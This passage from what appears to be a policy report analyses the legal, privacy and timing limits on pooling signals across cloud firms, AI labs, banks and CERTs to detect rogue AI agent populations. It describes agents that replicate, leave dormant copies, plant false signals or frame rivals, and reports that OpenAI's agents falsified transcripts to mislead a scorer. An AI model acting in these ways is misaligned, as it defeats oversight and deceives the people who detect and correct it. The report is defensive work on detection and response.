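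The Act's future has been uncertain since its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but public reporting as of late November did not show that Congress had enacted it.

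Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long-term renewal of the law because he wants it to forbid government pressure on social media companies over speech. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty had possibly deterred newcomers. Clouds and labs that don't routinely compare suspicious accounts would be newcomers of this kind. Daniel thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add newer problems such as distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

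Sharing under the Act is voluntary. A separate American rule, likely to take effect in early 2027, will require many companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. Forty minutes of failed logins would almost certainly not count as substantial.

### An AI lab gives a CERT a user's prompts

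Suppose the lab in the invented case finds that an account has asked its model for commands to break into hospital login pages, and the lab wants to send the prompts to CISA, America's national CERT. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry, store or process communications for the public from disclosing the contents of those communications. It makes exceptions when the user consents, when the provider is protecting its own rights or property, and when an emergency threatens death or serious injury.

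It is unclear whether the 1986 law protects prompts at all. Congress wrote it with email and rented computing in mind, and a chatbot user is not writing to another person. The law could cover the lab as a remote processing service, but that protection is limited if the lab is allowed to read the contents for purposes other than storage or processing, so a lab whose terms let it train models on prompts may fall outside that protection. A cautious lawyer would assume the law applies and look for an exception.

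The 2015 Act would cover the attack commands, because they describe a method of exploiting a weakness. It would cover the rest of the conversation only if that was also necessary to describe or identify the threat. The Homeland Security and Justice guidance advises particular care with text that users write, which is more likely to contain medical, financial or other private details. It also warns against sending whole hard drives or network logs in bulk.

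Liability protection also depends on how a company shares the information. It covers sharing through the Homeland Security Department's official channels, such as its web form or Automated Indicator Sharing. Sharing directly with another federal agency is also lawful but generally lacks liability protection. A lab employee who emails the prompts to a contact at the FBI could therefore leave the company more exposed than one who submits them through the web form.

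In Europe, the lab could again rely on a legitimate interest in network security. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also requires member states to allow voluntary exchanges of threat information. But if the account belongs to a business customer, the lab may be only a *processor*, which handles personal data on that customer's instructions. It would then need a contract or law that lets it act for its own security purposes.

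An AI lab can't assume that prompts affect no one just because an AI wrote them. An agent with no owner has no privacy of its own to protect, but its prompts might contain patient records it stole from a hospital, and the account it uses might belong to a customer whose password it stole.

### An American cloud company sends account data to a European authority

A French investigator might ask an American cloud company who rented a server that probed a hospital in Lyon. The customer's name, payment details and login addresses are account data. Different rules apply to the server's contents, meaning the files and messages on it.

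The Stored Communications Act restricts giving account data to a "governmental entity", which it defines as an American federal, state or local body. That law therefore lets a cloud company voluntarily give account data to a French investigator, but not the contents of communications unless an exception applies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't authorize sharing with the French government, because its definition of a permitted non-federal recipient excludes foreign powers. Under that Act, the company could share an indicator with an American hospital or CISA, but not directly with a French government CERT.

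The GDPR may also apply, for instance if the company's European subsidiary handles the account. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot in principle treat helping the police to detect crime as its own legitimate interest, because that is unrelated to its business. The company can still comply with a legal obligation to share data. It is unclear how far the ruling limits a cloud company that is also protecting its own network, so its lawyers may prefer to wait for a binding order.

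Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has made orders for data easier to send. A European prosecutor or judge can order a provider that serves the EU to produce data, wherever the data is stored. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. Orders for content require a judge's approval and a more serious offence than orders for basic account details. If complying would break American law, the provider can object, and a court in the country that issued the order reviews the conflict.

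These orders are available only in criminal proceedings, so a CERT that is comparing odd logins can't issue one. Police who obtain the customer's name may not be free to pass it to the CERT either. The older way to obtain contents is a request from one government to another. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their authorities send some orders directly to American companies. The EU opened talks on a similar agreement in 2019.

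### Exchanges between competitors

Competition law bars rivals from using information exchanges to coordinate prices, divide up customers or exclude another firm. Companies sometimes cite it as a reason not to share security information. But in a 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

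The 2015 Act wrote much of that reassurance into law as an antitrust exemption for sharing threat indicators and for helping to prevent or investigate threats. The exemption does not permit boycotts or exchanges of prices, costs or customer lists. Three cloud companies may therefore warn each other about an address that is attacking hospitals, but they would be unwise to share lists of their largest GPU customers to find names in common. Private set intersection would reduce this risk by revealing only the matches, though the firms would still need to limit which customers they compared.

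Europe has no equally broad exemption, but the Court of Justice's 2006 judgment in *Asnef-Equifax* offers some guidance. It concerned a register through which Spanish lenders shared borrowers' credit records. The court held that such a register did not in principle restrict competition if the market was not highly concentrated, the lenders stayed anonymous and all of them could join on equal terms. A few companies dominate cloud computing and frontier AI, so an exchange among them would receive closer scrutiny. Letting small hosting firms join would help. So would requiring each member to decide for itself whether to suspend a customer, because an agreement among members to refuse the same customer could look like a boycott.

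### The privacy objection

Many of the legal limits on sharing that frustrate investigators also protect people's privacy. A chat log may record a user's illness, marital problems or questions for a lawyer. Payment records can reveal a person's religion or political causes, and cloud records can show who runs an anonymous website. Someone who combined all three could learn more about a person than most of their friends know.

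Removing names would not solve this. In a 2015 study of credit card records for 1.1 million people, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that the places and days of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. Cloud and chat records would make people even easier to recognise. Almost all the pooled records would belong to innocent people, because rogue populations are rare or do not exist.

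The people affected would also struggle to defend themselves. Section 314(b) protects a bank that doesn't tell customers it has discussed them, and nobody may tell customers about a suspicious activity report. A freelancer whose agents work all night could lose an account because two records were wrongly linked, and never learn the reason. American fusion centers have treated lawful politics and religion as suspicious, and a government with pooled data for finding rogue agents might want to use it to find protesters or migrants. The 2015 Act already lets governments use shared indicators against some crimes besides hacking.

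European regulators raised similar concerns about banks. In March 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, questioned whether proposals for wider sharing between private firms were necessary and proportionate. Five Dutch banks had set up a joint company in 2020 to search their business customers' payments for signs of laundering. They began winding down this joint monitoring in 2024, when new EU rules made it impossible to keep searching every customer's payments together. *Project Aurora*'s simulation suggests that banks miss some laundering when they can't combine their data in this way. The privacy objection still applies if joint monitoring finds criminals, because the search can expose too many other people.

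### What limits would cost in detection

*Narrow queries*, each about one customer the asking institution has already flagged, would answer much of the objection. In the earlier example, each of four institutions sees a signal from 60% of rogue groups and 2% of innocent ones. If only the CERT may start an inquiry, it will miss 40% of the rogue groups, and its queries will cover 20,000 of every million innocent groups. If any of the four may start one, they will miss only 3% of the rogue groups, but their queries will cover nearly four times as many innocent ones.

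The institutions could instead use private set intersection to compare only the groups they have flagged, and open a file when two match. This would expose about 2,340 innocent groups per million to a human investigator and find 82% of the rogue ones. Agents that never reuse an identifier would still escape detection.

*Short retention* limits what a thief or a curious official can find, but it also destroys evidence before anyone knows its value. A 30-day limit would have erased the Medicare portal's June logs well before OpenAI's report in September. Institutions could keep a running score for each account and delete the records behind it, so that evidence arriving slowly would still accumulate. But analysts could then no longer check whether two scores came from the same observation.

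An *audit* would require staff to record who asked about whom and why, so that an outsider could look for searches made without specific grounds for suspicion. If the center handled 1,000 questions a week and each took ten minutes to document and review, this would occupy about four full-time staff who could otherwise investigate. The audit log would also need protection because it would list suspects. Apart from the staff time, an audit would have little direct effect on detection, and reviewers could use it to see which institutions' warnings were usually wrong.

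*Redress* is harder to reconcile with detection. A fair system would tell people that a shared warning had affected them, let them challenge it, and correct any mistake at every institution that received it. But immediate notice would also alert any agents using the account, which could move their files before investigators found the other copies. The center could delay the notice until an inquiry ended, but someone who had lost a server and a bank account would need an appeal within hours.

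Requiring each firm to find its own evidence before closing an account would prevent many of these mistakes. But in the same example, a firm that received a correct warning would find no signal of its own 40% of the time and would leave the agents' account open.

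## How long fusion takes and how far a population could grow meanwhile

Legal limits and extra checks protect innocent customers, but they take time, and a rogue population could grow in the meantime. How much it grows depends on how fast it doubles and how long institutions take to combine what they know.

### Seven parts of the delay

The table splits the fusion delay into seven parts and gives each an invented length for the case of the rented server and the hospital. The count starts on the Monday the customer rents the server and generously assumes that people work through the weekend.

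| Part | Days | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Local detection | 4 | The agents do something that leaves a record |
| Decision to report | 1 | Somebody notices the record |
| Legal review | 2 | Staff know roughly what they would send, and to whom |
| Transfer | 1 | A lawyer or a standing agreement allows it |
| Linkage | 2 | Analysts have records, or answers about them, from at least two institutions |
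| Assessment | 1 | Analysts have linked some of the records |
| Authority to act | 1 | Managers or officials have an assessment to rely on |

If each step waits for the one before, the delay is 12 days. Nobody can send a record before legal approval or link it before it arrives, but other steps can overlap. The hospital's lawyers can read the log while its managers decide whether to report it. Analysts can weigh the first links while colleagues look for more, and can brief the people who would suspend the server as they go. These overlaps cut the delay to nine days: four for detection, two for legal review, one for transfer and two for linkage.

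Speeding up a step saves no time if a longer step is running at the same time. If the managers decide in an hour instead of a day, the lawyers still need two days.

All the institutions can look for odd records at the same time, but fusion has to wait for the fragment that starts the inquiry, which in this case is the hospital's log. Real delays can occur at other points. In the Medicare case, part of the delay came after OpenAI had found its agents' access to the portal.

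### Growth during the delay

If a population doubles every *T* days, a delay of *L* days multiplies it by

growth factor = 2^(*L*/*T*)

If a population of agents doubled every three days, it would be 4 times as large after a six-day delay, 8 times as large after nine days, and 1,024 times as large after 30 days. OpenAI took roughly nine days to recognise its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, although the number of agents in that case did not grow in this way.

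The three days are only an illustration. Nobody has measured how fast a rogue population doubles, and the answer makes an enormous difference.

| Delay | Doubling every 3 days | Every 7 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 9 days | 8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 12 days | 16 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 30 days | 1,024 | 20 | 2 |

Once somebody has noticed a population that doubles every month, almost any of the arrangements in this report would be fast enough. But if the population doubles every three days, cutting three days from any part of the delay halves the number of agents that defenders have to find.

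Shortages of compute or money would slow the growth. At Bollinger and colleagues' estimate of $75 a day for a very active agent, a population that had grown from ten agents to 10,240 would cost $768,000 a day. Agents on hijacked devices would avoid that bill but would eventually run out of devices they could break into. If there were room for only 1,000 agents and growth slowed steadily toward that limit (a logistic curve), ten agents would become about 75 after nine days, compared with 80 if there were no limit. After 30 days there would be about 910, compared with 10,240. The limit would make little difference in the first days, when a quick response would do the most good.

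A growing population would also be easier to notice, which should shorten local detection. It would not shorten the later parts, because a lawyer takes as long to approve a report about a thousand agents as one about ten. The growth also doesn't stop when defenders begin to act. To keep a population that doubles every three days from growing, they would have to remove about 21% of it every day.

### Reporting deadlines and what starts them

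Existing deadlines apply mainly to the decision to report, the legal review and the transfer. The table's last column shows how much a population that doubled every three days would grow in the time allowed.

| Rule | Time allowed | What somebody must first recognise | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE draft, first report to the exchange | Four business days | An AI incident or near miss | 2.5 to 4 times |
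| EU's NIS2 directive, early warning | 24 hours | A significant incident | 1.3 times |
| NIS2, fuller notification | 72 hours | The same incident | 2 times |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (not yet in force) | 72 hours | Reasonable belief in a substantial incident | 2 times |
| US bank's suspicious activity report | Normally 30 days | Facts that may justify a report | 1,024 times |

Four business days usually means four to six calendar days, depending on whether a weekend intervenes. SAFE's draft would also have members warn affected organisations as soon as possible, and according to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data. Axios reports two slower steps, a preliminary public account within 30 days where appropriate and an update on repairs within 90 days. Only the warning to affected organisations and the first confidential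 report could help anyone catch agents that were still spreading.

*NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* explains that both NIS2 periods run from when an organisation becomes aware of a significant incident, so the fuller notification is due two days after the early-warning deadline. The American rule implementing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is late. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA missed its September target, sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and was still waiting for approval on 11 November.

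American banks may take another 30 days to file a suspicious activity report if they have not identified a suspect, though they must telephone law enforcement at once about matters that need immediate attention, such as an ongoing laundering scheme. The extended deadline suits investigators building a criminal case but is far too long for tracing agents that replace their accounts every few days.

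AI developers also have deadlines for reporting incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. These deadlines help little with openly published models, because their developers can't see the copies.

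None of these clocks starts when the agents start running, and in the invented case they might never start. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, NIS2 counts an incident as significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. Forty minutes of failed logins would hardly meet that test, and a busy server is not an incident at all.

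Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* describes how staff can spend hours deciding whether to report an incident, even when something is plainly wrong. An operator at a water utility notices that a control system is communicating with the outside world, which could be a misconfigured device, a curious researcher or the start of an attack. Staff then have to work out whether the rule covers the utility, whether the event is serious enough to report, and who has the authority to decide. The 72-hour reporting period begins once they have a reasonable belief based on facts, which doesn't require a confirmed finding but still takes some investigation. The deadline therefore comes later for a firm that investigates slowly, and the reporting period may never begin for one that doesn't investigate.

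Shorter deadlines would help less than they appear to. In the Hugging Face case, a 24-hour deadline starting when OpenAI made the link could have affected only the last day of a delay of over three weeks.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, which follows a defined event, from information sharing, which is ongoing and needs no trigger. It warns that treating them as the same thing produces badly scoped rules that are hard to enforce. Fusing unexplained partial signals depends on information sharing, which relies on trust and has no deadline.

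### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Once analysts have an assessment, someone still has to decide what to do with it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes exercises in which RAND explored that decision. RAND ran the same two-hour scenario, called Robot Insurgency, with four groups over two months starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the Principals Committee, the senior group within the National Security Council that makes recommendations to the American president.

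The scenario began with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. At first, the players did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

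In the first half, players in all four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because the answer determined what they should do. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move against possible Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue agent, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could not easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could have ruled out the right response.

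The players also could not tell whether more attacks were coming, so they leaned towards more aggressive measures, including preventive steps that would themselves cause disruption. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they couldn't say which ones to shut down, and they doubted that the government could shut them down at all.

After learning that AI agents were responsible, players still wanted to know what the agents were trying to achieve and whether anyone could communicate with them. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They noted that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about the agents' behaviour, a dependence that also slows fusion.

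Some responses, which the players called "no-regret" options, made sense whoever the attacker was. They included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could start on these before the assessment was complete, so only the decisions that depended on attribution would have to wait.

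The exercises are useful evidence of what decision-makers would ask for, but little evidence of how long getting it would take. The designers supplied the attacker's identity after a week, in which a population that doubled every three days would have grown fivefold. The exercises also opened with deaths and a worldwide emergency, so players didn't have to notice early signs such as a busy server. Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and nine of the 12 in one group were junior analysts, so the players' choices may not resemble those of a real cabinet. RAND plans further runs, some of which may give players the means to attribute the attack quickly. That would show whether attribution helps as much as the players expected.

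### Ways to save time, and the mistakes they invite

*Automated exchange* shortens the transfer from a day to minutes, but it spreads mistakes just as quickly. If the hospital mistypes an address, dozens of firms may block an innocent customer before anyone checks, so corrections have to go out through the same channel and every entry should expire. Automation can also speed up linkage if the reports use common terms. In the form it introduced on 9 November, CISA asks victims to describe attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. This lets the agency compare reports that might otherwise seem unrelated. But if staff have to fit unfamiliar behaviour by AI agents into existing categories, they may make unrelated incidents look alike.

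*Pre-agreed queries* speed up linkage. The CERT could ask every institution on the same day whether it had already flagged an account that used the address, instead of questioning the cloud company, the payment firm and the lab in turn. But every recipient then learns about the suspicion, including those with nothing to contribute, and any of them might leak it. Asking more institutions also produces more coincidental matches. If each of 50 institutions has a 2% chance of an innocent match, the chance of at least one is 64%.

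*Standing liaison staff* can shorten the time it takes to decide whether to report. An analyst who knows whom to call at the cloud company, and when that person works, can ask about forty minutes of failed logins without first deciding whether they deserve a formal report. Britain's money-laundering taskforce works partly this way. However, in informal calls people may trust a respected colleague's hunch more than the evidence deserves, and an unrecorded hunch can easily lead to circular reporting.

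*Pre-cleared legal agreements* shorten legal review. A fact sheet on the AI playbook from CISA (2025) illustrates the general idea by promising to set out in advance how partners can share information, what protections apply and what the agency will do with the information. For internal preparation, Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies to involve lawyers in assessing an incident from the beginning, as part of a legally privileged investigation. That may speed up a mandatory report, but a company that treats its findings as privileged may be slower to discuss them with anyone else. Pre-cleared agreements are hard to draft because broad terms let staff send private records that nobody has examined, while narrow terms require lawyers to review every unexpected kind of record.

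In the hypothetical timetable, abolishing the two-day legal review saves only one day, because the managers still need a day to decide. Automating the transfer saves another day, and asking everyone at once could cut linkage from two days to one. Together, these changes would cut the delay from nine days to six, and the population's growth during it from eightfold to fourfold. Local detection takes four of the remaining six days, and none of the three changes shortens it.

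Rehearsals can speed up every step that depends on people, especially getting authority to act. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set clear rules for escalating a loss-of-control incident and practise them regularly. Staff who have rehearsed know who can suspend a server at night, and a rehearsal may reveal that the person named in the plan has left the company. Rehearsing may also make staff better at recognising the rehearsed case but worse at recognising others. RAND's scenario would be a poor rehearsal for analysts because the emergency is obvious from the first minute. A more realistic one would begin with four unremarkable records among hundreds of similar ones that have innocent explanations.

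### Acting on partial evidence

A firm can also act before the assessment is finished if it can undo the action. The cloud company could freeze the rented server for 24 hours without deleting anything, and the payment firm could hold new payments. The other institutions would then have a day to answer questions while the agents on that server were paused.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, compares measures of this kind to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. They are automatic, agreed in advance and quick to reset. He recommends them for accidental loss of control, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. Against an AI system that deliberately resists control, he prefers considered, authorised steps that escalate and stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. He argues that an adversary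 adapts, whereas an accident stops once someone breaks the connection driving it.

A rogue population could be of either type, and nobody would know which at the start. His framework concerns catastrophes and leaves out detection and verification, so a cloud company can't use it to decide when to freeze a server. But it allows targeted isolation as an early step against an adversary, which is close to a short hold. He also warns that contained systems may leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when the restrictions end. A hold that expires before investigators have found the other copies achieves little. If defenders froze half of a population and the rest kept doubling every three days, the active part would be as large as the whole original population three days later.

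The right threshold for a hold depends on how many innocent customers it would affect. In the earlier example with four signals, requiring two signals instead of three for a hold would catch many more rogue groups, but it would interrupt 2,340 innocent groups per million instead of 32. A day without a server might be tolerable if it affects a few dozen customers who get an apology and compensation, but not if it affects thousands, some of whom may be running a clinic's booking system. Firms could exempt critical services from automatic holds, but that would give rogue agents a reason to hide among them.

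A hold also alerts the agents that somebody suspects them. If the population is large and spread over many providers, quietly mapping its accounts for another day might be better than immediately freezing one server. At a three-day doubling time, the population would grow by about 26% during the extra day, but the mapping might reveal most of the other copies.

### Signals that an adversary plants

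These shortcuts all assume that fragments are genuine traces, but agents that knew how defenders worked could plant false ones. For example, they could hijack a rival firm's server and probe a hospital from it, so that the cloud company froze the rival. If holds were automatic, the agents could make defenders shut down services.

Decoys could also overwhelm the analysts. In the four-signal example, a group that shows all four has a 45% chance of being rogue. If the agents planted all four signals on ten innocent groups per million, that chance would fall to about 1%.

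Planted evidence could also affect attribution. Human hackers have already planted such evidence. In 2018, malware disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that its makers had forged a technical detail to implicate a North Korean group. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. In RAND's scenario, a similar forgery pointing to China could have led the players to prepare for a confrontation with the country whose help they most needed.

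There is no public evidence that AI agents have framed an outside party in this way. OpenAI's agents did falsify parts of their own transcripts to mislead a scorer, so tampering with evidence is plausible.

Analysts can give less weight to details that an intruder chooses freely, such as the language of a code comment, and more to records that are hard to fake or that the agents may not know exist. For example, a settled bank payment is harder to fake than a line in a log. Analysts can also require independent observations from two institutions before anyone takes a step that is hard to reverse, such as deleting an account or blaming a government. If the second check takes a day, the population can grow as much as it would during any other day of delay. That may be too long to wait before placing a 24-hour hold on one server, but it is clearly justified before accusing a foreign state.
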